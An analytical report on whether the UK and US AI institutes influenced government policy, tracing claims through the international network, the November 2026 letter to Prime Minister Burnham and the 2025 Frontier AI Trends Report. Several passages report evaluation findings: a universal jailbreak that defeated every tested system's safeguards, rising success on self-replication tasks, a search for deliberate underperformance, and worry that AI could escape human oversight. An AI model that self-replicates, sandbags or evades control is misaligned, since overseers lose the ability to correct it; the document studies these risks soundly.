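# Did the UK and US AI institutes shape government policy? Their own claims checked against the public record

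## What the two institutes claim, and how a claim of influence can be checked

In 2023 the British and American governments each set up a small technical body to test advanced AI models and report the findings to ministers and officials. Both bodies, and the politicians who speak for them, have since claimed that this work shapes government decisions. These claims need careful checking because nearly all of them come from people with a stake in the answer, and much of the testing is confidential.

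### The institutes

The UK institute opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and both names are abbreviated to AISI. Until July 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) then announced that DSIT's functions would be divided among other departments and that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. As of 30 November 2026, the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT, in the footer beneath the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

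The AI Security Institute is well funded by the standards of such bodies. The UK government, in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), put its initial funding at £100 million. The institute has since reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. An opinion piece in Mint says the government granted it £240 million in 2025, which would last between three and four years at £66 million a year.

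The US institute is smaller and has been renamed twice. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, and began as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In the autumn of 2026 the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super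 Intelligence'* (2026).

The US institute's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure, according to the Associated Press (AP) in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The AP also reported that the institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the institute's officials had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. The halt in publication matters most for checking claims of influence, because it leaves outsiders with less to compare with policy.

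Neither institute can compel a company to do anything. Developers submit models for testing before release under voluntary agreements, and NIST, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the word "voluntary" for both those agreements and the standards that the US institute helps to write. In Britain, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to give it a statutory footing. Nearly two years later the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, was still promising to legislate "wherever necessary". At the end of November 2026, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister was asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation,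 so the government probably had no power to require these things. Any effect the institutes have on policy therefore comes from persuading people, mostly colleagues elsewhere in government.

### Activity, output and influence

The institutes' public statements mix three kinds of claim. Activity is work done, such as the number of models tested. Output is something others can use afterwards, such as a report or a piece of software. Influence is a government decision that came out differently, or at least rested on different reasons, because of the institute's work. An institute can establish the first two largely from its own files, but establishing influence requires evidence from whoever made the decision.

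*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), which the UK institute published in December 2025, lists ten achievements. In it Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, summed up the year's work as "rigorous science, turned into practical action".

| Achievement | Kind of claim | Law, rule or government decision named |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First Frontier AI Trends Report | Output | None |
| 2. More than 30 models tested to date | Activity | None |
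| 3. New methods for evaluating models | Output | None |
| 4. Vulnerabilities found and fixes prompted | Influence on companies | None |
| 5. Open testing tools, including Inspect | Output | None |
| 6. Programmes for outside researchers | Activity | None |
| 7. Exercises and briefings across government | Activity | None |
| 8. International network of institutes | Influence on governments | The network's launch and its new form |
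| 9. Closer work with developers | Activity | Memoranda between the UK government and three companies |
| 10. The institute's own strategy, culture and leadership | Activity | None |

No item names a law, a regulation or a domestic policy decision that the institute's work changed. Two items mention something that governments agreed. The eighth, on the international network, is the only one in which the institute claims to have helped bring about a government act that anyone could look up. The ninth mentions memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, which all include commitments to work with the institute. Those commitments are evidence of the institute's standing, but they don't show whether it shaped the terms.

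The seventh item comes closest to domestic influence. Beaumont described exercises and briefings that helped teams across government plan for emerging capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis, but he did not identify a plan that changed. He was more specific about companies, naming OpenAI and Anthropic as partners in testing safeguards against biological misuse and giving a count of 62,000 vulnerabilities from an exercise with the security firm Grey Swan. The omission may be innocent, since a year-end blog post is not an audit and work with national security partners may have to stay secret. Still, the institute's own list of its best work does not identify any decision it altered in 2025.

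The institute had set a higher standard a year earlier, when Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that its evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene". This claims only that the evidence is there for governments to use, and it would be true even if no government ever used it. Ilott and Leung supported the claim with a count of 16 models evaluated. By the 2025 review the count had passed 30, but the review still identified no decision to intervene, nor any reasoned decision to hold back. If test results persuaded ministers to leave a model alone, that would also be influence, though outsiders would be especially unlikely to see it.

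The claim to inform government needs even more caution. The institute's stated purpose is "to inform governments", and its May 2024 progress report described measuring risks "so that policymakers are informed" as its core work. For a body inside a ministry, this is true almost by definition. Its staff work for the government, and its own website has described Leung as both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. While she holds both posts, the institute informs the government whenever she reads her team's results. Checking the claim requires a named recipient, a finding, a date and a decision that was still open on that date.

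### Six steps and five grades

A claim of influence can be taken through the same sequence each time:

1. Fix the exact wording. "Informed", "shaped" and "caused" require different proof, and "we" in an institute's post can mean the institute or the whole government.
2. Find the text of the decision: the statute, executive order, consultation response or summit statement. A press release is a poor substitute, because press offices tend to describe decisions in firmer terms than the text supports.
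3. Compare dates. Work finished after a decision cannot have shaped it. Publication dates can mislead, though, since officials inside government may read results months before the public does.
4. Look for attribution. The decision-maker may cite the institute in the text itself, in Parliament or Congress, or in evidence to a committee.
5. Look for other causes, such as another agency's advice, a campaign, a foreign government's move or a public scandal.
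6. Ask what would have happened otherwise. Successive drafts, or testimony from people who argued the other side, can sometimes answer this. Usually nothing public does.

The result is one of five grades.

- Attributed uptake: the decision-maker's own text or recorded words cite the institute's work as a reason for the decision.
- Recorded contribution: a public record shows that the institute took part in making the decision, without showing what difference it made.
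- Match only: the decision resembles the institute's findings or followed them in time, but no record links the two.
- No public trace: nothing public confirms or refutes the claim, often because the work is confidential.
- Contradicted: the record conflicts with the claim, for instance because the decision came before the work that supposedly shaped it.

A separate label, "named role", covers policy texts that give an institute a task, as American presidential documents repeatedly do. Such a text is good evidence that its drafters knew of the institute and thought it useful. But a government can assign work to a body that had no say in the assignment, so a named role does not count towards any grade. "Credit-claiming" means that an institute or a minister takes more credit for a result than the record supports.

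The grades rank the evidence for influence, which is an imperfect guide to how large the influence was. A minister could cite test results to justify a decision already made on other grounds, and the claim would still earn the top grade. A sceptic is more likely to make the opposite error and treat a missing citation as proof of no influence. Policy papers do not list every internal note behind them, advice is often given orally, and Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. A briefing that stopped a bad policy before it was announced could be the most valuable thing either institute did, but it would be graded "no public trace". A missing citation therefore leaves the question open, and a claim is graded "contradicted" only where something else in the record conflicts with it.

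### A worked example: the international network

The eighth item in the 2025 review is small enough to check step by step. Beaumont wrote that "the international network we helped launch two years ago" had evolved into the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes and offices that compare methods for testing AI. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) dates the name change to 8 December 2025, earlier in the month that Beaumont wrote.

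The two claims in this sentence are that the institute helped to launch the network and that the launch took place around December 2023. Throughout the review "we" means the institute, so a role for British diplomats alone would not support the first claim. But the claim is only that the institute "helped", so it would be true if the institute did part of the work.

The earliest decision text is the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published on 21 May. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to it at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted. They expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", but gave no date, budget or list of members. In a more firmly worded press release the same day, the UK government said in the headline that leaders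 had agreed to launch the network, and in the opening lines that nations had committed to work together to do so.

Six months later, on 21 November 2024, the members gathered in San Francisco "to launch" the network, according to its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Even the membership had evidently not been settled at Seoul, since Germany and Italy signed there but were not among the ten founding members, while Kenya was a founding member but had not signed.

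There is good evidence that the UK institute took part in the network, and some of it comes from other bodies. In the week of the Seoul summit, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced that its team would attend and that "we want to build a network of AI Safety Institutes". The network's mission statement describes the leaders of the members' institutes and offices, including the UK's, as having come together to collaborate. The network finished its first joint testing exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, before the San Francisco meeting. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch ...* (2024) credits technical experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes with leading the exercise. This acknowledgement is stronger evidence than the UK institute's own account because NIST is a partner with its own claim to credit.

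The American part was at least as large. The Departments of Commerce and State hosted the November meeting, and the US institute became the network's first chair. TIME, reporting from the event, described the members as "brought together by the U.S. Departments of Commerce and State". Official accounts of Seoul also differ by country. The British press release quoted Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan as saying the UK had "spearheaded the global movement on AI safety". Four months later, NIST wrote in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce ...* (2024) that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the network's launch at Seoul.

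The same thing happened with the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* emphasised Britain's new role as Network Coordinator. NIST said that the US institute had hosted the meeting and that the preliminary consensus there "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts". Both accounts can be true. Hosting is a recorded contribution, but NIST's statement about the consensus describes only a resemblance, and NIST benefits from that resemblance. On its own, the statement would be rated match only.

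The network might have existed in some form without the UK institute. By May 2024 Japan, Singapore and the United States also had institutes, and the Atlantic Council (2024) noted that the EU and the United States had already agreed in April that the EU's AI Office and the US institute would work together. But the British institute was the first of its kind, and its government co-hosted the summit where participants jointly committed to try to create the network. Drafts of the Seoul text, or correspondence about who proposed the paragraph on the network, might settle the question. Beaumont's wording does not require proof that the institute was necessary, because a body can help to launch something that others would have launched anyway.

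The claim of participation therefore counts as recorded contribution. It does not count as attributed uptake, because the leaders at Seoul commended the creation of safety institutes in general and did not cite the British institute's work as their reason for wanting a network.

The public record contradicts Beaumont's date. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the network "will meet for the first time next week", and a later AI Security Institute post gives the same month as the date of establishment, only 13 months before the review. Counting from Seoul would make the network about 19 months old, which could generously be rounded up to two years, but Seoul produced only an ambition, and the institute's own report that week described the network as something it wanted to build. Beaumont may have been counting from Bletchley, where 11 countries and several leading companies agreed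 to collaborate on safety evaluations and from which the Seoul signatories traced their own work. That agreement did not create a network of institutes, and in December 2023 the UK institute was only about a month old.

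## The November 2026 letter to the British Prime Minister

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July, warned a committee of MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he named the UK institute as a source for the warning. The evidence here is better than for the international network, because the institute put its advice in writing and Burnham spoke on the record a day after receiving it. But he had been planning a global agreement on AI since at least September, so the letter cannot explain everything he announced that day.

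### The sequence

On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. According to 10 Downing Street, he pressed both on what they were seeing in their research, how much the pace of progress concerned them and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days. The institute's letter is dated Sunday 29 November, and Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026), an AFP report, says the institute sent it that day.

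On Monday Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, the House of Commons panel that scrutinises the Prime Minister's work. His office issued a press release at 15:14 and published de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to him ten minutes later. Burnham's own two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), appeared on the government's website at 19:49.

A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take online services down days earlier. Burnham told the MPs that AI tools had enabled it, but *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that other government statements that day did not confirm this. In less than a week, the attack, the calls and the institute's advice had each given the Prime Minister a reason to speak about AI, so it is hard to attribute his warning to any one of them.

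### What the institute argued

This account of the four-page letter's argument relies on Downing Street's release and on the passages that Reuters, the AP and other news organisations quoted or summarised. The longest quotations appear in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

The directors were mainly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Companies already use their current models to help build the next ones, and the directors wrote that this practice was accelerating and had brought full self-improvement much closer. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays Politico's reporting, adds another step in the argument, that signs of self-improvement may become available only once the process has begun. If so, a government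 that waits for clear evidence may act too late.

The directors also wrote that existing safety techniques already had serious limits, and that they knew of no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News reports that they cited warnings from several authorities and from AI companies that the technology may already be crossing safety thresholds.

They concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they were "highly uncertain" about this. The reported passages give no probability or date.

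Those passages also contain no test result. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes Burnham's comments as based on the institute's research, and cites its finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and later in under five. But ITPro does not say that these figures were in the letter. The figures also measure skill at cyber tasks, so they support the point about pace much better than the point about self-improvement. The institute usually bases its claim to inform policy on its testing. Burnham passed on to MPs the judgement of its directors, which may draw on the testing but goes well beyond it.

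### The letter's words and the Prime Minister's

Burnham quoted the letter's conclusion and told the MPs whose it was. For other passages the credit is less clear.

| Subject | The institute's letter | Burnham on 30 November | Did he credit the institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" | Quoted the sentence, including the words "highly uncertain" | Yes, as "the conclusion they reached" |
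| Self-improvement | The prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" | Used the same words | Unclear |
| Safety techniques | They have "significant limitations", and there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for much more capable systems | No reported quotation | No reported credit |
| Tipping point | No such phrase in the reported passages | "We're at the tipping point" | Partly, for the thinking behind it |

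The Straits Times attributes the phrase about self-improvement to the letter, while the AP report carried by the American station WSOC-TV attributes it to Burnham. He was probably reading from the letter or paraphrasing it closely. Downing Street says Burnham's view on the tipping point came from conversations with both the institute and the heads of the laboratories.

Burnham included the institute's hedge when he quoted its conclusion, but he was less cautious in his own words. In the press release he said it looked as though "we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involved little or no human work, which would be a tipping point. He told the committee that the tipping point had arrived. The institute's directors were unsure whether capabilities would outpace control at all. Anyone who heard only his line about the tipping point would think the directors were more confident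 than they were.

The warning is a clear case of attributed uptake, since Burnham publicly cited the institute's assessment by name as a reason for it. He also credited the companies, and the public record doesn't show which had more effect on him.

### What Burnham announced

The warning came with several announcements, and the evidence for the institute's influence on them is weaker.

One was a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. Downing Street said the committee would unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, but did not say what had prompted it. A Prime Minister can create such a committee on his own authority, so the letter could have prompted it even though the announcement came only a day later. But AI had already gained standing in Cabinet. At the end of July, Fortune quoted praise for Burnham's decision to appoint an AI minister who would attend Cabinet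 meetings (Ahmed, 2026). The public record does not show whether the committee came from the letter or from an earlier plan. Timing is the only evidence of a link, so the committee is classed as match only.

Burnham also set out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
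- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on human control is the closest to the letter, which was about the ability to oversee and control AI. The others resemble ideas that were circulating well before the letter. In a letter of 4 September on the UK Parliament website, a committee chair asked the AI minister whether reporting requirements were adequate after the summer's incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent checking had also come up in the Commons. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asking Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute.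 AI for good was already a theme of the speech Burnham planned for the UN General Assembly in September.

Amodei is another possible source. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed risk assessments, testing, auditing and independent evaluators. Burnham spoke to him two days before announcing the guardrails, which similarly emphasise outside checks. But Amodei also wanted measures to manage the pace of frontier development, and none of the guardrails does that, so Burnham did not simply adopt Amodei's list. Because the guardrails have so many possible sources, they also count as match only.

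The origin of the "Manchester Compact" is easier to trace. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to reach this agreement on AI safety at its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, at the end of Britain's year as president. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported on 22 September, citing Politico, that Burnham intended to use the presidency to broker a worldwide deal on AI. That was more than two months before the letter, so the letter could not have produced the plan for a G20 agreement, and neither the institute nor Downing Street appears to have claimed that it did. The name and the four guardrails seem to have come after the September report.

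The institute had a place in the September plan. Burnham told reporters that British expertise, including the institute's, could help the country act as an "honest broker". This shows that he saw the institute as a diplomatic asset, but not that any of its findings had led him to seek a deal.

The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies. These roles may eventually give the institute real influence over the compact, because whoever drafts a technical standard usually makes many choices that politicians never revisit. Downing Street did not say whether the institute had proposed the work or been told to do it.

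### Whether Downing Street had already chosen its course

Burnham may have already decided what to do and used the letter to support it. The September announcement makes this at least partly true of the compact. He had also acknowledged AI's "risks to national security" in the Commons that month, and he called the heads of two laboratories the day before the institute sent its letter. The press release covered a Cabinet committee, a diplomatic programme and an amendment to a cyber security bill, and officials probably did not agree all three in a single Sunday. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggested a political motive, saying that Downing Street felt it had to "show that it has a grip on the issue".

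The letter's date, however, is limited evidence of when the institute's influence began. Downing Street referred to conversations with the institute "over recent days", so the directors may have given Burnham the same advice orally before writing the letter. He had also said in September that warnings from people knowledgeable about AI had made him think again. Stanciuc does not identify those people. If they included the institute's staff, its influence began earlier than the letter suggests, but no public record shows that they did.

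The clearest change between September and November was in Burnham's sense of urgency. In September he said he did not want to be a "doom-monger" and would assure President Trump of Britain's measured approach. In November he still told the Liaison Committee that he did not wish to be alarmist, but he called for urgent international agreement and said the world could not wait for the 2027 summit to act. According to The Week's summary, the Financial Times saw a significant shift in a Prime Minister for whom AI had seemed "largely peripheral" when he took office. Tom Ough wrote on UnHerd that it had taken the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". This is the most direct independent support for the letter's influence, but Ough is a commentator with no reported inside knowledge of the decision, and he also names the attack as a cause.

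Downing Street says Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, but neither the press release nor the Reuters, AP and AFP reports say whether he had also commissioned it. If his office requested a letter for the committee session, the directors were probably supplying evidence for a speech he already meant to give, even if they believed every word of it. If they wrote unprompted, they are more likely to have changed what he said. The letter was published within a day, which suggests it was written with the public in mind, but that could have been the directors' own idea.

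The letter probably gave Burnham wording and some urgency for a policy whose main goal he had already chosen. That is more influence than either institute can usually document. The sceptical reading is well supported for the compact, but much less so for the timing and tone of the warning.

### Effect on binding decisions

A Prime Minister who repeats an adviser's warning does not commit the government to anything, and most of what Burnham announced was not binding. He asked companies to be transparent but did not require it. The institute's standards are for discussion, and the compact depends on agreement among governments, including those of the United States and China. The Cabinet committee was a firm decision, but it changes only how ministers organise their own work.

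The government's position on domestic law was much the same before and after the letter. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that on 20 November the government answered a call from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for comprehensive AI legislation by emphasising the role of existing regulators. Ten days later, when MPs asked Burnham about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. The government had set no timetable for a bill. The reported passages of the letter do not ask for legislation, so his answer doesn't mean that he rejected the institute's advice.

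The largest sum in the press release also came from an earlier decision. The Budget had allocated another £500 million to a package that included frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much of this would go to the institute. The institute's advice may well have helped to secure the money, but the letter came after the decision.

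### Reactions and the first days of December

Amodei endorsed Burnham's position the same day. In a statement quoted by Vanguard, he agreed that humans must stay in control of AI and said the principle "needs real mechanisms behind it". His support is weak evidence that the institute's analysis was right, since he had been urging similar caution for months and had just discussed the subject with Burnham. He also said Anthropic would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. This was more concrete than anything Burnham had publicly requested, but WSOC-TV's report does not link the delay to the letter or the Saturday call.

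Others wanted the government to go further. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. He doubted that laboratories would voluntarily open themselves to inspection, as the plan relies on them to do.

On 4 December King Charles hosted a meeting at which the Ditchley Foundation published ten principles for responsible AI. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Burnham had mentioned the event to the Liaison Committee, and the principles overlap with his guardrails on human control and transparency. According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, they grew out of a gathering the King had convened within the previous three months. People outside the institute were working on similar ideas that autumn, which is another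 reason to be cautious about tracing the guardrails to the letter.

The compact already faced difficulties. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting published the same day, described American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to agreement on the four principles. It also mentioned internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

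## The 2025 Trends Report and the promise that it would inform policy

The institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025, eleven months before its directors wrote to Burnham. The report was much longer than the letter, was written for a general audience, and gave the first public overview of the institute's test results. The government issued a factsheet the same day promising that the report would inform policy.

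The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that the report "will be used to inform policy decisions". This forecast specifies no decision, department or deadline, so nobody could prove it wrong. It could be confirmed if a minister or department publicly gave the report as a reason for doing something, and there has been nearly a year for that to happen.

### The promise and the report's stated purpose

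Informing policy was only one of the purposes listed in the factsheet. The government also wanted to improve public understanding, be more open about the institute's work, shape debate and guide its dealings with AI developers.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was more cautious about policy. It said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations" but gave decision makers clearer data. In it, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the report put evidence "at the heart of how we think about AI". Neither he nor Jade Leung, who was also quoted, mentioned a decision that the evidence might affect.

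In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute said it aimed to promote a shared understanding among governments, industry and the public. It told readers not to treat the report as a forecast, a ranking of developers or a full review of the literature. The disclaimer about policy recommendations comes from the press release, not from this guidance, although Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* credits the institute with being careful on the point. The institute came closest to a recommendation in its conclusion, where it called for stronger safeguards, independent testing and collaboration. The factsheet lists all three among things the government was already doing.

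The promise and the disclaimer are compatible, since evidence can inform a decision without recommending one. But together they require very little of ministers, because almost any later government decision, including a decision not to act, could count as informed by the report.

### What the institute had measured

The institute based the report on tests of more than 30 AI systems over two years, beginning in November 2023. Most were large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) released between 2022 and October 2025. Staff gave the models exam-style questions and simulated hacking exercises, hired or trained experts to break the models' safeguards, and ran trials with human volunteers. They usually repeated each task ten times per model. The institute did not label the models or companies in its results and withheld the details of the most dangerous tests, which makes the findings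 hard for outsiders to reproduce. It also warned that it might be underestimating what the models could do.

The cyber results were among the most widely repeated. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and by 2025 they completed about half. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete at least one task normally requiring a human expert with ten years' experience. The Trends Report is also the source of the eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks, which the institute called an upper bound and which resurfaced in coverage of Burnham's warning.

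The headline finding in biology was that models had overtaken people with PhDs on the institute's question sets. A less quoted result is probably more useful to a policymaker. The institute asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with access to a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet.

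The finding on safeguards changed as other people repeated it. The institute had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. It also compared two systems released six months apart. Breaking the first took an expert ten minutes, with a method that was already public, and breaking the second took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and the institute stressed that progress elsewhere was uneven. The press release described the difference between the two systems as an improvement "between model generations", and Computer Weekly changed this to "multiple model generations". Anyone who relied on the news coverage would have been more reassured than the results justified.

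### Citations since publication

Six general web searches for the report's title covered Hansard (the official record of Parliament), ministers' written answers, House of Lords Library briefings, policy papers, and documents on the screening of synthetic gene orders. The searches did not use Hansard's own search engine or cover select committee reports, regulators' publications, impact assessments or consultation documents, so the counts are minimums.

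The searches found one parliamentary briefing and two speeches that cite the report itself. They also found at least nine statements in which ministers cited the institute or its testing more generally. The table shows the citations up to early March 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they cited | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| For debate on 8 January | House of Lords Library | The report, by name | Background |
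| 8 January | Lord Leong, for the government | Tests of more than 30 models | Support for existing policy |
| 26 January | Lord Hunt, Labour peer | A sentence from the report | Argument for a new policy |
| 26 January | Baroness Lloyd, minister | The institute's research, in reply to Hunt | Support for existing policy |
| 29 January | Lord Hunt | The report, as the institute's December report | Argument for a new policy |
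| 29 January | Baroness Lloyd | Tests of more than 30 models | Support for existing policy |
| 3 February | Lord Leong | "More than 30" tests | Support for existing policy |
| 24 February and 5 March | Ministers, in three written answers | The institute's work | Background |

The clearest background citation is in the House of Lords Library briefing, which prepared peers for a debate on keeping advanced AI under control. The briefing cites the Trends Report in its main text as evidence that the capabilities a model would need to "evade human control are improving". Two footnotes cite it again, one on models that deliberately underperform in tests and one on the institute's job. The briefing cites the International AI Safety Report much more, in ten of its 44 footnotes. During the debate, Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, thanked the Library for its notes, but he had found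 them useful for a definition of artificial general intelligence. Nobody named the Trends Report, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes Hansard.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath made the most direct use of the report. On 26 January, in an exchange republished by Westminster Brief, he quoted the institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI and urged the government to talk to other countries about controls. Three days later he quoted the passage at greater length and called for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people).

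The passage Hunt chose introduces the section on loss of control and does not report a test result. The institute went on to say that many experts took the possibility seriously but that it was uncertain. Its tests were narrower. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and found none. Hunt mentioned neither result. His argument relied on the institute's judgement of what could go wrong, as did Burnham's warning ten months later.

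Baroness Lloyd of Effra, then a minister at DSIT, replied on 26 January that the institute's research was "advice the Government listen to and take very seriously". The searches found no stronger statement from a minister, but she did not link it to a decision. She immediately went on to restate the government's position that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it.

Lloyd also told peers that the UK AI Security Institute had reported a sharp rise in capabilities, "with continued growth almost certain" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). The institute was much more guarded in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, where it wrote that the report's trends are "not guaranteed to continue". Lloyd may have had another document in mind.

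The debate on Hunt's moratorium is the best example of the institute's work being used to support a decision already made. Lloyd defended voluntary testing by saying that working closely with AI companies had allowed the institute to test more than 30 models, and that "we think this is the best way to proceed". She declined to speculate about new legislation. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, said he had talked to colleagues at the institute and at the Alan Turing Institute, and thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Parallel Parliament's record of the debate shows speakers using the institute's work, or conversations with its staff, to support opposite conclusions.

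On 3 February Lord Leong told peers that the institute had conducted more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months", according to Parallel Parliament. The report's figure is more than 30 systems in two years, and in January Leong had mentioned 30 models without that time limit. He probably misspoke, but the error suggests that the government was using the number mainly to show that the institute was busy.

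None of the documents or speeches searched cites the report as a reason for a decision, so the factsheet's promise is graded "no public trace". A single citation in a consultation paper or a regulator's guidance could change that grade.

A citation would have been natural on some occasions. On 8 January, for example, Leong told peers that the Technology Secretary would look at what more the government could do about the risks of AI chatbots. Leong did not mention the institute's survey, published three weeks earlier, in which a third of 2,028 people in the UK said they had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year.

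The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July 2026, warns that new technologies are giving more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk research at low cost. This is close to what the institute found with its untrained volunteers. But the paper's discussion of these risks does not name the Trends Report and also covers gene synthesis and laboratory robots, so the similarity alone does not show that the Trends Report informed it.

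The table contains no citations of the report itself after January 2026. By spring, ministers had newer examples to cite. When peers discussed national security on 16 June, a minister pointed to the institute's access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the September letter about the OpenAI incident, published on the UK Parliament website, the committee chair also asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

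### Whether policy citations are a fair test

The institute could reasonably argue that citations of the report are a poor measure of whether its results influenced policy. It explained in *5 key findings* that it had until then shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, and was publishing because the public needed them too. If so, the ministers and officials most likely to act on the results had probably seen many of them already, and would have little reason to cite a later public summary.

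A small piece of evidence suggests that this happens. The Lords Library quotes a written answer, which it dates to 17 December 2025, in which Narayan said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". The institute used the same two phrases, in the same order, in the report it published the next day. Either the minister's officials had the institute's draft or both were using a standard government line. Readers of the answer could not have known of any link to the institute, and the record does not show who wrote the words first.

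The report did reach a public audience. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) summarised the findings for technology companies on the day of publication, and the law firm CMS did so in a briefing the following month. Hunt's speeches also fit the institute's account of how shared evidence works, in which the institute publishes a finding, a politician outside government uses it, and a minister has to answer in public. That happened within six weeks, though the minister answered by restating existing government policy.

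Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, said on 8 January that the institute asks what models currently do, and that somebody else has to ask what they should do. A table of capabilities cannot settle the choice between Hunt's moratorium and Lloyd's reliance on existing regulators. It can influence policy by making the question more urgent, but that influence is very hard to trace.

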